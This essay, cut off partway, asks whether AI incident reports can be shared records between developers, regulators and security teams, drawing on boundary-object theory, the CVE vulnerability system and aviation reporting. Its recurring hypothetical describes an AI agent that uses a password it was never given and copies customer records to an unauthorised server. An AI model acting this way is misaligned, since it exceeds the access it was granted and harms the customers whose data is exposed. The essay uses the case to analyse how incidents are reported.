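# AI incident reports as boundary objects: can developers, regulators and security teams share one record?

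## Cooperation without agreement: a zoology museum, a radar laboratory and the AI incident report

An AI incident report is a written record of an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm. Companies that build AI models, security teams, researchers, journalists and government agencies all write them. Some also record near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Like accident reports in aviation, they are meant to help people who were not there learn what went wrong and try to prevent the next incident. Organisations can only learn from each other's reports in this way if the reports are comparable, so the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the standards bodies ISO and ETSI have worked on a standard AI incident record, a common set of fields for anyone to fill in.

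The people who would share such a record mean different things by "harm". In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) to delete old files from its online storage. The agent doesn't have permission to open one of the folders, but it finds a password in a settings file, uses it, and copies a few thousand customer records onto a server where they should not be. A day later an engineer notices and deletes the copies. As far as anyone can tell, no outsider saw them.

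The developer of the model wants to know whether it behaved as intended. The developer asks whether the instructions ruled out borrowed passwords, and whether the model does the same thing when engineers run the task again. The developer classifies incidents by the kind of model behaviour involved, and may well conclude that the model worked fine if the customer had told the agent to get the job done by any means.

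The company's security team, which detects, contains and investigates intrusions, asks whether anyone or anything breached a system. In this case, there was plainly a breach. The team wants the password, the list of machines and the hours of access, and it counts the exposure of the records as harm even if nobody read them.

A regulator asks whether the event crossed a legal threshold. The EU AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident". Laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident". An event that doesn't meet the statute's definition may not count as an incident for the regulator, even if it was serious for the security team.

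The three groups can disagree even about the incident's date. The security team dates it from the first use of the password, the developer perhaps from the training run that gave the model the habit, and the regulator from when the company found out. A real incident, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, raised all three kinds of question.

Two ideas from the study of science suggest that developers, regulators and security teams may not need to agree on a definition of harm before they can share a record. A *boundary object* is something that several groups use in different ways, loose enough to fit each group's work but stable enough to stay recognisably the same thing. A *trading zone* is a setting in which groups with different beliefs agree on local rules of exchange without agreeing on what the exchanged things mean. Both ideas come from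 historical cases in which groups cooperated successfully without agreement. It is much less clear that they apply to AI incident reports, because the company that has the facts may benefit from keeping quiet and its competitors are among the readers.

### The museum at Berkeley

The sociologist Star and the philosopher Griesemer (1989) developed the idea of the boundary object in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, using letters and field notebooks from the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Their study covers the museum from its beginnings to 1939. Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded it in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. It was a research collection from the start, with a notice on the front door that there were no public exhibits.

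Darwin had said little about the exact environmental forces that drive natural selection. Grinnell wanted to extend Darwin's theory by showing how environments change and how species change with them. For this he needed records of which animals lived together in which place, at what time of day and in which season, over tens or even hundreds of years, which was more than any one scientist could gather.

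The people who did gather it had other aims. Alexander cared little about the content of the theory. She saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a record of it, so she paid for the building, the salaries and the expeditions, approved the expenses in minute detail and contributed over 20,000 specimens. Amateur naturalists enjoyed the camping trips, believed in conservation and hoped for a part in real science. Backwoods trappers wanted money. In a 1911 letter, Alexander complained that it was nearly impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull, and that the extra care needed in skinning annoyed them. The university's administrators judged the museum by money and prestige and were happy to house it as long as Alexander paid.

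Star and Griesemer give two reasons why this worked, one of which is a set of rules for handling specimens. A collector had to number everything from an expedition in a single series, record where each specimen was caught, including the altitude and county, and describe the habitat in a notebook with a standard format. "Without a label", a zoologist told Star and Griesemer, "a specimen is just dead meat". Grinnell told collectors in a handout to write full notes even when the information looked worthless, since nobody could foresee what later researchers would need. The rules were strict but easy to learn, and they dealt only with how to collect, so a collector could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory, or while disagreeing with Grinnell's.

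Grinnell also had to limit how detailed his instructions were. Sloppy collecting would have ruined the data, but overly elaborate instructions would have hindered people who were already busy camping in the wilderness and dealing with coyotes. Star and Griesemer describe the result as a mesh fine enough to give the products scientific value but wide enough for amateurs to get through and enjoy the trip.

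The other reason is the boundary objects themselves, which Star and Griesemer define as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". They add that such objects have a weak structure in common use and a strong one in use at each site, which matters a good deal for forms and databases. Everybody at the museum could point to the same stuffed bird, for example, and nobody had to persuade the others to see it as they did. To the trapper it was a sale, to the amateur a contribution to science and a souvenir of a good trip, and to Grinnell one entry in a long list from which he would later map a species' range.

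The museum is one case, though, and a successful one. Star and Griesemer concede that their account has a "managerial bias" because the university's archives kept the papers of the director and the patron but far less from the collectors, let alone the trappers. They also note that boundary objects are only one way to deal with conflicting views, and that others include coercion, silencing and imposing one group's picture on everyone else. They think a protocol that merely imposes one group's vision is "sure to fail", but a museum that depended on volunteers is a poor test of that claim.

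### Four types of boundary object

Star and Griesemer distinguish four types of boundary object, in a list they say is not exhaustive. They were writing about natural history, so the counterparts in incident reporting given here are this report's extension of their scheme.

A *repository* is an ordered pile with a standard index, such as a library or the museum itself. It helps groups that use different units of analysis, because each can take what it needs without negotiating with the rest. The obvious counterpart in AI is an incident database. A security researcher can find every case involving a stolen password, while a regulator counts the cases in hospitals and a developer looks up those involving its own models. Their units can differ too, since a developer may regard ten thousand bad answers as one fault in one model, while a consumer agency may regard them as ten thousand injured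 customers.

The second type, the *ideal type*, is a description that fits no particular thing exactly and is useful because of this. Star and Griesemer's example is the species, a concept that matches no single specimen. Star gave another example in a 2010 essay, which appears in German translation in Star's *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017). The nineteenth-century physiologist David Ferrier had mapped the functions of a monkey's brain by applying electric current to its surface. Having no human subjects, Ferrier copied the circles from the monkey's brain onto a drawing of a human one. Star compares this to explaining the traffic in Cleveland with a plan of the Paris metro. The paper was still an enormous success, because it gave physicians and laboratory scientists something to point at when they talked to each other, and those who needed a real map for an operation adjusted it.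 In incident reporting, severity scales and stock scenarios such as "loss of control" are ideal types too. They help lawyers and engineers talk to each other, but they do damage when someone takes "severity 3" for a measurement.

*Coincident boundaries* are common outlines with different contents. Amateur collectors and professional biologists both drew maps of California with the same state border, but the collectors filled theirs with trails and campsites, and the biologists with shaded "life zones". An incident's outline is the information that lets three organisations know they are talking about the same event: an identifier, a start, an end and the systems involved. In the case of the borrowed password, the developer's file may hold test runs of the model and the security team's file a list of machines without causing problems, as long as both have the same identifier. But if the developer's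 outline includes every customer whose agent did something similar and the security team's includes only one company's servers, the two reports look like two incidents, or like one incident with contradictory facts.

Finally, *standardised forms* let people in different places report in the same way. The museum gave its amateur collectors one to fill out whenever they caught an animal. According to Star and Griesemer, the advantage of these forms is that they delete local uncertainties, so the information stays the same wherever it goes. The equivalent in an incident record is the data element, a single defined field such as the date, the type of harm or the system involved. But an engineer who is fairly sure that the agent opened the customer records, and cannot prove it, has to tick "yes" or "no", so the record leaves out the doubt.

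A standard AI incident record would combine several kinds of boundary object. It would be a form used to fill a repository, and its fields would define the boundaries of each event. Star and Griesemer expected such combinations and wrote of systems of boundary objects.

### The radar laboratory

The historian of physics Peter Galison reached a similar conclusion from a different question. Many historians and philosophers, most notably Thomas Kuhn, had argued that scientists with different theories use the same words in different senses and so talk past one another. Galison's book *Image and Logic* (1997) adds that even physicists working at the same time are divided. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders have separate journals, conferences and ideas of what counts as a demonstration. The book explains how they still manage to work together.

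Galison's *Trading Zone*, which condenses the argument of the book, takes its answer from anthropology. Peoples with little in common trade all the time. In the Cauca Valley in Colombia, peasants descended from slaves buy goods from white landowners and work for wages on their sugar farms. The landowners believe that money is neutral and grows when invested. Some of the peasants believe that a banknote hidden in a godparent's hand at a baptism receives the blessing meant for the child, and will later return to its owner with other notes. Both groups can still buy and sell eggs, because they only need to agree on the procedure and on when the goods are equal in value.

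Galison's example from physics is the mass of the electron in the early twentieth century. Max Abraham thought the electron was a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved. Henri Poincaré added another force to keep it from flying apart, and Albert Einstein abandoned the electromagnetic picture and started instead from measurements with clocks and rulers. On Kuhn's account, no experiment should have been able to compare these concepts of mass. Yet two experimenters, Kaufmann and Bucherer, measured how magnetic and electric fields deflected fast electrons, and all four theorists accepted that the results bore on their theories. When Kaufmann's results contradicted Lorentz's theory, Lorentz gave up the hypothesis and said he was "at the end of my Latin". The theorists agreed on what a mark on a photographic plate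 meant for each theory, although they never settled what mass was.

AI incidents are a fairly close parallel. The developer, the security team and the regulator may never agree on what harm is, but all three can read a log entry showing that a password was used at 14:07, and each can say what it implies for the question they need to answer.

Galison's main case of a trading zone in one building is the Radiation Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed during the Second World War. It began in late 1940 around a British device that could produce microwaves for radar. Physicists and radio engineers had not worked closely before, but microwave radar required them to. Galison explains elsewhere that the wires, capacitors and resistors of ordinary radio were about as long as the microwaves, so they acted as antennae. The engineers needed new components made of hollow copper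 boxes and cylinders, and they needed physicists to calculate how waves would behave inside them.

The founders laid out the laboratory like a radar set. Each of the radar's five parts (modulator, magnetron, antenna, receiver and indicator) had its own area, where engineers and physicists sat side by side. An engineer who had recorded sound for Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer shared the indicator area with a physicist from Yale. One experimental physicist said at the time that the seating mattered because talks seldom went into enough detail to mean much and written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread".

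That remark should worry anyone who puts great hopes in a common incident record, because the record is a written report. By this physicist's account, written reports failed at the Radiation Laboratory, while daily contact across a desk worked.

People who trade for long enough develop a *contact language*, a simplified shared vocabulary. Galison borrows several stages of this development from linguistics. A jargon is a handful of terms for one purpose. A pidgin has some grammar and covers more topics, but nobody speaks it at home. A creole is a full language that a new generation grows up speaking. *Image and Logic* finds something like a pidgin in how the theorist Julian Schwinger presented microwave calculations at the laboratory. Schwinger recast them as equivalent circuits, diagrams that a radio engineer could use without following the underlying field theory. A study of the same laboratory,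 *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones*, argues that such projects practically cannot do without a contact language.

On this scale, AI incident reporting has a jargon. "Jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) means roughly the same thing to an engineer and to a policy official, and the fields of an incident form are also jargon, because they are terms with a fixed use for one task. With a pidgin, a regulator could ask a follow-up question and understand the reply. A creole would be the language of a profession of AI accident investigators, with its own training and members who had never belonged to another profession. Staff at the Radiation Laboratory had years of shared work in which to develop a common language, whereas the people who handle an AI incident may spend a few weeks on calls together and never meet again.

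In *Trading Plans* (2013), a contribution to a book on city planning, Galison welcomes the use of the idea outside physics, in disputes over a wooden village in Finland, parking spaces in Naples and the renovation of façades in a Sicilian town with a Mafia problem. These disputes are closer to incident reporting than the radar work is, because the parties did not all want the same outcome.

### Who compels whom

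The landowner and the peasant in the Cauca Valley do not trade as equals, and the peasant cannot easily walk away. Galison does not dwell on this in his picture of the market, but Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman, scholars of science and expertise, made it central to a 2007 paper. They classify trading zones by whether the parties collaborate freely or one coerces the other, and by whether their cultures merge or stay apart. *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research* summarises the resulting types.

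| | The cultures merge | The cultures stay apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Collaboration** | Inter-language: the groups build a new common language | Fractionated: the groups share either an object or people who speak both languages |
| **Coercion** | Subversive: one group's language overwhelms the other's | Enforced: an elite's expertise remains a black box to everyone else |

The boundary object is thus one special case of a trading zone, in the upper right-hand cell. It shares that cell with what Collins and colleagues call *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk competently with specialists about their work without being able to do it. They consider this the normal condition in much new interdisciplinary work, and usually the first step towards a common language. For example, a security analyst has interactional expertise if they can talk sensibly about how developers train models but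 have never trained one.

A compulsory incident report does not fit any cell of the grid. The lower right-hand cell is the closest, since the law compels the report and the cultures stay separate, but in that cell the party with the power also has the knowledge. With AI incidents, the regulator has the power to compel a report, while the developer understands the model and holds the logs. A regulator can force a company to fill in the field "cause" but has little means of telling whether the answer is a good one. Neither the museum nor the radar laboratory had this arrangement.

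The lower left-hand cell describes a less obvious risk. Security teams have written up incidents for decades, and whoever designs an AI incident form will be tempted to start from theirs. Such a form has fields for the attacker, the flaw and the affected machines. A developer who fills it in will describe the agent with the borrowed password as an intruder or a flaw, because the form has no field for anything else, and after a few years people may stop noticing that the agent was neither. Choosing the fields is a use of power, even without open conflict. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *boundary object*, Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports, argues that creating a boundary object always expresses hegemony to some degree.

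### What does not count as a boundary object

By 2010 the term had become so popular that people kept asking Star whether anything was *not* a boundary object. In a late essay answering the question, Star set out three components of the original idea and complained that most people using the term had kept only one.

The popular component is interpretive flexibility, which means that different people see different things in the same object. Star points out that this is true of nearly everything, including the American flag and the Beatles, so saying it explains very little. The other two components are about work. A boundary object grows out of what groups need to get something done together, and its material or organisational structure fits those needs. The groups also move back and forth between a vague version in common use and a specific version that each group develops for its own purposes,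 while keeping the vague version intact for the others. Star would rather study the people who make, advertise and sell flags than collect opinions about the flag, and thinks the concept is most useful at the scale of organisations.

This disqualifies many documents. Suppose a developer publishes a four-page account of an incident, and a security team, a regulator and a reporter each interpret it differently. That shows only interpretive flexibility. For the account to work as a boundary object, the security team would have to turn it into search rules for its own network, the regulator would have to turn it into an entry in a case file, and some of what they learned would have to be added to the shared version. An outsider can check whether anything was added, so this is a better test than asking whether people find a report useful.

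The online essay *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)* points out that something that connects two communities may not reach a third, and that it may stop working when the communities' needs change. A record that developers and security teams both like might be useless to a regulator. So if two of the three groups are happy using a format, that is weak evidence that it works for all three.

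Star also warns that successful boundary objects turn into standards. Over time, people, often administrators or regulators, try to control the movement between the vague version and the specific ones, and to make the two equivalent. Every standard, Star argues, produces *residual categories*, such as "other", "none of the above" and "not elsewhere classified". The people and things placed in these categories may in time form the basis of new boundary objects, and the cycle starts again.

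Two finds in the archives had led Star to this. Nineteenth-century doctors in England gave the families of epileptic patients printed checklists for recording the symptoms and times of seizures. The families filled them in and added notes in the margins about things the checklists didn't cover: too much hot soup the day before, a ride alone in a carriage, exposure to the night air. The doctors filed the sheets and ignored the notes. In a box of receipts from Grinnell's museum, Star found a dried-up bluebird and a letter from a man who had picked it up in his front yard and wanted to know what it was. The bird was useless as a specimen because it had no proper label or record of its habitat, but Grinnell apparently could not bring himself to throw it out.

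Some incidents will not fit the categories on an incident form. The agent that borrowed a password had no motive in the sense that a security form means, and it did not malfunction in any ordinary sense, so an honest clerk would tick "other" under "cause". If AI agents do this sort of thing often, the most important new kind of event will be recorded in the least informative category on the form, so it is worth tracking whether the share of reports marked "other" is growing. That share will be larger if the form is standardised before people know what kinds of event there are.

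### Four conditions for a shared record

The two cases share some features that look like more than coincidence, and four of them are reasonable conditions to test on other shared records. These four are an inference from the cases, as neither Star and Griesemer nor Galison lists them.

Contributing to a shared record has to be easy. The museum's rules added only a little writing to a trip that the collector wanted to make anyway. In the early 1990s Star helped with a shared electronic system for biologists who were sequencing the genome of a worm, and visited more than forty laboratories during the project. Staff would say on the telephone that they used the system. When Star arrived, someone would look around for it, remember that the only person who knew it, a postdoctoral researcher, was away that day, and say that they were just about to use it. They liked the program well enough but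 could not make it part of an ordinary day. For an AI developer, the hours spent on a form are probably the smallest part of the burden. A report can also bring lawsuits, bad press and questions from customers, and no improvement in the form's design will remove those risks.

Each party has to get something it values. The museum paid trappers, gave amateurs scientific classifications in return for their specimens, and gave the university prestige. Only Grinnell had to care about the evolution of environments. It would therefore be a mistake to base an incident record on a general wish for safer AI. A security team might contribute in exchange for early warnings, and a regulator gets the means to do its job. It is harder to say what a developer gets, and knowing that others are safer is a weak incentive if those others are competitors.

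The other parties have to be able to inspect the object. Later researchers could take Grinnell's specimens out of their drawers and measure them again. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had carried out the electron experiments properly, so he analysed Kaufmann's data in detail and designed a modified version of the experiment. The trade in results continued despite this distrust because there was more to examine than Kaufmann's word. A summary approved by a company's lawyers gives a sceptical reader no such evidence to check.

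Someone also has to maintain a shared record. Grinnell wrote that any fact, specimen or record out of order "is lost", and thought that writing labels took exceptional talent and training. The museum also had to protect its collection from the beetles it kept to clean skeletons, which escaped and ate other specimens. Alexander paid for this work year after year. Incident records need similar maintenance, because first reports are often wrong and the errors stay in the database unless someone corrects them.

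The museum met all four conditions, so its success alone cannot show which of them made cooperation possible, or whether something else did, such as a rich and determined patron. Only cases in which one of the conditions fails can help distinguish these explanations.

The list leaves out rivalry because scientists compete, as companies do, and the museum flourished even though Grinnell competed hard. In November 1907 he urged Alexander to have the museum's own people write up a collection of Alaskan mammals. He granted that the federal Biological Survey would do it faster, but he wanted "a center of authority on this coast". Star and Griesemer also repeat a story, possibly apocryphal, that Grinnell and David Starr Jordan of Stanford divided up the animals between their universities, with the fishes going to Stanford and the birds and mammals to Berkeley. Many scientists also won't show their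 data to anyone until the paper is out.

But a scientist who withholds data gets no credit for it until publication, and so has a reason to release it eventually, whereas a company may profit from keeping an incident to itself for as long as nobody finds out. Outsiders also have less access to the facts of an AI incident. If one collector kept his California gophers to himself, another could go and trap some. Only the developer and its customer have the logs of the agent that borrowed a password, and nobody else can collect that evidence independently. The main question about any shared record is therefore whether outsiders can establish the facts without the owner's help. They often can with flaws in ordinary software, and rival software companies have kept a common list of those flaws for decades.

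## Vulnerability identifiers: a shared record that rival software companies use

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each software flaw its own number, such as CVE-2021-44228, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The US non-profit MITRE launched it in 1999 with federal sponsorship, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Taking part is voluntary. Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and Samsung all publish flaws in their own products there, where competitors and customers can read about them.

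A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A CVE record can therefore exist even if no one has been harmed, which makes it easier to write than an incident report.

### What a record contains and who writes it

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, require little of a record. It must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, give the flaw's type or cause, describe the flaw in prose, and link to at least one public page with details. Whoever writes the record may leave the cause open until they know it. The record doesn't need a severity score, a list of victims or an opinion about who was at fault.

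The rules also give two flaws separate numbers if a vendor could fix one without fixing the other, but products that contain the same faulty code share one number. AI incident reporting would need a similar counting rule before a developer and a consumer agency could compare their totals.

As the number of flaws grew, the programme let other organisations assign numbers too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) counts 458 of these numbering authorities in 40 countries by mid-2025. The authorities include research firms, national response centres and open-source projects, but many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. A vendor that joins gets the first chance to assign the number, can have it ready on the day it announces the flaw, and writes the official description.

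A vendor loses that first chance if the flaw is already public and the vendor declines to number it or doesn't answer within 72 hours. A supervising body then decides whether the flaw exists and, if it does, has another authority assign the number, also within 72 hours. Other authorities should accept a vendor's finding that its product has a flaw, but anyone may dispute a finding that it has none.

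### One flaw from discovery to patch

Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team privately told Apache that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a particular line of text. Apache assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in its own software, and it reserved CVE-2021-44228 for this one. The details became public on 9 December. By the next day, Apache had released a corrected version and published the CVE record, with the maximum severity score of 10.

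Thousands of other products contained Log4j. Cisco, IBM and VMware each had to work out which of their products did, and each published a list under Apache's CVE number, so a hospital's security team could search all three lists for that number. Within days, researchers found that the fix was incomplete, and Apache gave the remaining flaw a second number, CVE-2021-45046. Apache first scored this flaw 3.7 out of 10, then raised the score to 9.0 when it turned out that attackers could use it to run their own code. Everyone could keep using the same CVE number after the score changed.

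### The number and the score

Severity scores can change like this because they are separate from the identifier. Most scorers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They answer eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, whether a victim has to click on something, and how much confidential data it exposes. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9.0 or higher is rated critical.

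According to its specification, CVSS scoring is meant to be "agnostic to the individual and their organization", but even one person can score the same flaw differently on different occasions. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and gave each of them four flaws to score. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Published scores may vary less, since participants reported that about ten people usually contribute to a score at work. In the survey, 85% found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

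Organisations disagree with each other as well. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores that numbering authorities gave 44,180 flaws with those in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where the US standards agency NIST adds details to CVE records. For 73% of the authorities, at least one of the eight answers for the median flaw differed from the NVD's. The final scores differed for 61% of the flaws in the statistical analysis (26,931 of 43,997).

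Where Zhang and colleagues found a disagreement, vendors tended to score flaws in their own products about 1.2 points higher than the NVD did, and security researchers tended to score flaws about 1.1 points lower. This is evidence against the worry that a company will always be lenient when it grades its own flaws. It doesn't prove that vendors are candid, because the factors in the model explain only about 12% of the variation in these gaps, and the pattern depends partly on who scored first.

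Some of the disagreement is legitimate. A company that distributes software with an extra security feature switched on may give a flaw a lower score than the original developers did, because the flaw is harder to exploit on its customers' machines. Other differences are hard for an outsider to explain. Zhang and colleagues looked at 159 groups of Microsoft flaws in which the description, the type of weakness and the product were identical. Microsoft's own scores differed within 75 of these groups, and the NVD's within 62. Authorities may write descriptions from templates, so the scores may reflect real differences that a reader can't see.

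The list works despite all this because its users only have to agree on which flaw they are talking about. In Star and Griesemer's terms, the number is a coincident boundary, a common outline that each group fills in for itself. It also makes disagreement visible. Zhang and colleagues could compare the two sets of scores only because both sides had attached them to the same vulnerability numbers. Unlike an incident form that offers only "yes" and "no", the programme also lets the authority mark a record "disputed" if someone contests whether the flaw exists at all. The authority must then add an explanation.

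Scores still matter a great deal to the companies involved. Zhang and colleagues note that government orders and the credit card industry's security rules rely on NVD data, so a higher score can mean urgent and expensive work for customers. Because the identifier is separate from the score, a vulnerability can be recorded even while companies disagree about its severity.

### When the vendor would rather say nothing

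A vendor can't count on keeping a flaw secret. Under the usual practice of *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and gives it time to prepare a repair before the details come out. Many finders set a deadline and publish when it passes, even if the repair isn't ready. Google's research team Project Zero, for instance, has long given vendors 90 days. The CVE programme sets no deadline and leaves disclosure policies to its members.

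A vendor might still try to silence finders by making them accept restrictive terms before it will deal with them. The August 2026 rules added a penalty for this. A numbering authority must offer a way to request a number without terms that would hinder publishing the record, or lose its right to go first.

A vendor that refuses to assign a number doesn't necessarily keep the flaw off the list either. MITRE, which acts as an authority of last resort, accepts a request from the finder if the vendor is unwilling or unreachable and the claim looks valid. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, describe a case in which a vendor and another numbering authority, acting for a researcher, could not agree on whether a reported flaw was a vulnerability. MITRE put the two in touch, but the other authority eventually published the record, and the vendor lost the chance to write it by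 holding out.

Vendors who dispute a record are sometimes right. In August 2023 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, complained about a new CVE record for a bug that curl had fixed in 2019. The bug could make the program wait the wrong length of time before retrying a download, and the NVD had scored it 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The NVD later cut the score to 3.3, and the record is now marked "disputed". Curl became a numbering authority a few months later, which gave it first say over future claims of this kind.

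Anyone who loses a dispute can appeal through the programme's hierarchy, up to a Council of Roots made up of the bodies that supervise the numbering authorities. If the council declines to hear the case, the decision one level down is final under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*.

The list is a poor guide to the flaws that companies find in their own products, unless they choose to publish them or someone else finds them too. When a vendor's own staff find a flaw and repair it quietly, there is no outside finder to set a deadline for publishing it. Under the rules, authorities should, but don't have to, publish a flaw that could do significant harm or that requires others to act. They also may not assign a number to a flaw that nobody intends to make public.

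### Who keeps the list going

CVE has depended on US government funding as heavily as Grinnell's museum did on Annie Alexander's. The government has been the programme's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. In April 2025 the contract with MITRE nearly ended. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* recounts that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the programme, reportedly extended the contract at the last minute for 11 months, to March 2026.

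The programme has continued past that date. In September 2026 CISA published a plan for what it calls a "Quality Era", and one of its officials promised to sustain the list "into the foreseeable future", according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). A planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill would write the agency's role into law, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA has argued against private ownership of the list because companies have conflicts of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology would prefer a successor that several governments fund and run together.

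Besides money, the CVE program is now strained by the volume of records, as AI tools help researchers find flaws much faster. By mid-September 2026, the year's total had passed 67,000 and was forecast to reach 96,000 by the end of December (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). By 18 November it had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Quality is also a problem. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records lack a machine-readable product identifier. Without one, a security team can't automatically check whether it runs the affected software.

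NIST has stopped trying to analyse every flaw in the NVD and now adds details only to those that meet certain criteria. "Our ability to keep up is just not there", NIST's Harold Booth said in an April 2026 talk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. NIST has moved its backlog of flaws from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", except those that attackers are known to have exploited. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has already given one (The Hacker News, 2026).

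After this last change, if the numbering authority is also the vendor, most customers may see only the vendor's score. Zhang and colleagues found that people may read a missing NVD score as agreement. When they counted missing scores as agreement, the share of authorities whose median flaw showed a difference in scores fell from 73% to 48%, although no scores had changed. Letting each group make its own judgement works well only as long as someone pays for the second judgement.

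The funding scare also drew attention to Global CVE, a system with no single point of failure that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, started in 2025. Each numbering authority issues identifiers without asking a central body. Existing CVE numbers fit into the scheme under an authority numbered 0, and ETSI's format for AI incidents borrows from the scheme. However, two authorities can more easily give the same flaw different numbers, which someone then has to match up. A central list avoids some of this matching through its rules on which authority assigns a number first.

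### From software flaws to AI

The CVE rules bar numbering authorities from deciding whether to assign a number solely on the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence among the examples. An ordinary bug in the software around a model, such as one that lets strangers read a user's files, is therefore no harder to number than a bug in a web browser. It is much less clear whether a model's *behaviour* can be a vulnerability.

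The programme's definition of a vulnerability covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. In the case of the agent that borrowed a password, a habit of using any password it finds seems to fit this definition. Under the programme's rules, an authority that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number anyway, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

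A developer could reply that the agent's owner left the password where the agent could read it, so perhaps the fault was in the owner's settings. With jailbreaks, the developer could point to a rule that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique is not normally a vulnerability, and today's safety filters are imperfect. Harms outside security are a clearer case. A model that gives dangerous medical advice, or rejects job applicants because of their race, has not necessarily exposed, altered or blocked access to anything, so a regulator may care a great deal about an event that CVE does not cover.

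Counting vulnerabilities would be difficult even if everyone accepted that a model's behaviour can qualify as one. Under the rules, two flaws count separately if a vendor could fix one without fixing the other. With ordinary code, an engineer can usually tell from the lines that need changing. A model's behaviour is spread over billions of numerical weights, and training away one jailbreak may remove several others or create a new one. It could be reasonable to assign one identifier to a whole family of jailbreaks or one to each prompt, and the totals would be very different.

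AI developers also have less reason to publish flaws than software vendors, who have to tell customers about a flaw so that they install the repair. Many AI models run only on the developer's own servers, so the developer can change the model without users having to do anything. CVE accepts flaws in such services and has a tag for them. But it advises against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available, which would leave out models that a laboratory uses only internally.

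As of 2026, the equivalent for AI is still mostly a plan. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Sharing information and incident reports ranked second, after a national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems, and the paper describes the systems for sharing them as still to be built. The US government has a new AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown. They thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first, though that doesn't settle what counts as a flaw in a model.

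A shared list of AI flaws could still copy much from CVE, because outsiders can often find these flaws. If a public model tends to use passwords it was never given, a researcher can leave a password in a test folder, see whether the model uses it, and give the developer 90 days to fix the flaw before publishing it.

Unlike a vulnerability, a past incident is not something a researcher can discover by testing the model. An incident record can still borrow CVE's practice of giving each entry a common number and its rule that each organisation may judge the harm separately. But it can't rely on a researcher who finds the problem and sets a deadline for disclosing it, so something else has to make companies report the incidents that only they know about.

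## Aviation near misses and driverless-car crashes: two reporting systems with different incentives

US transport regulators have tried two ways of getting people to report what only they know. In aviation, pilots report their own mistakes voluntarily, and the government promises not to punish most honest mistakes. For self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance, the government orders the companies to report crashes and can fine them if they don't.

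### A warning that stayed inside one airline

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

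The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, started a reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so pilots who reported their own mistakes risked punishment. In April 1976 it therefore brought in NASA, which researches aviation but has no power over licences, to receive the reports through what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA funds the system, but NASA pays for its director, an arrangement that NASA (2016) describes as a way to assure independence and confidentiality.

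Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics and drone crews can all report something that went wrong or a hazard they have noticed.

### What happens to a pilot's report

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends through the altitude of another aircraft. Nobody is hurt, and the pilot submits a report online or on paper. Under the process described in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that should be fixed, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. If the controller has reported the same event, they combine the two reports into one record.

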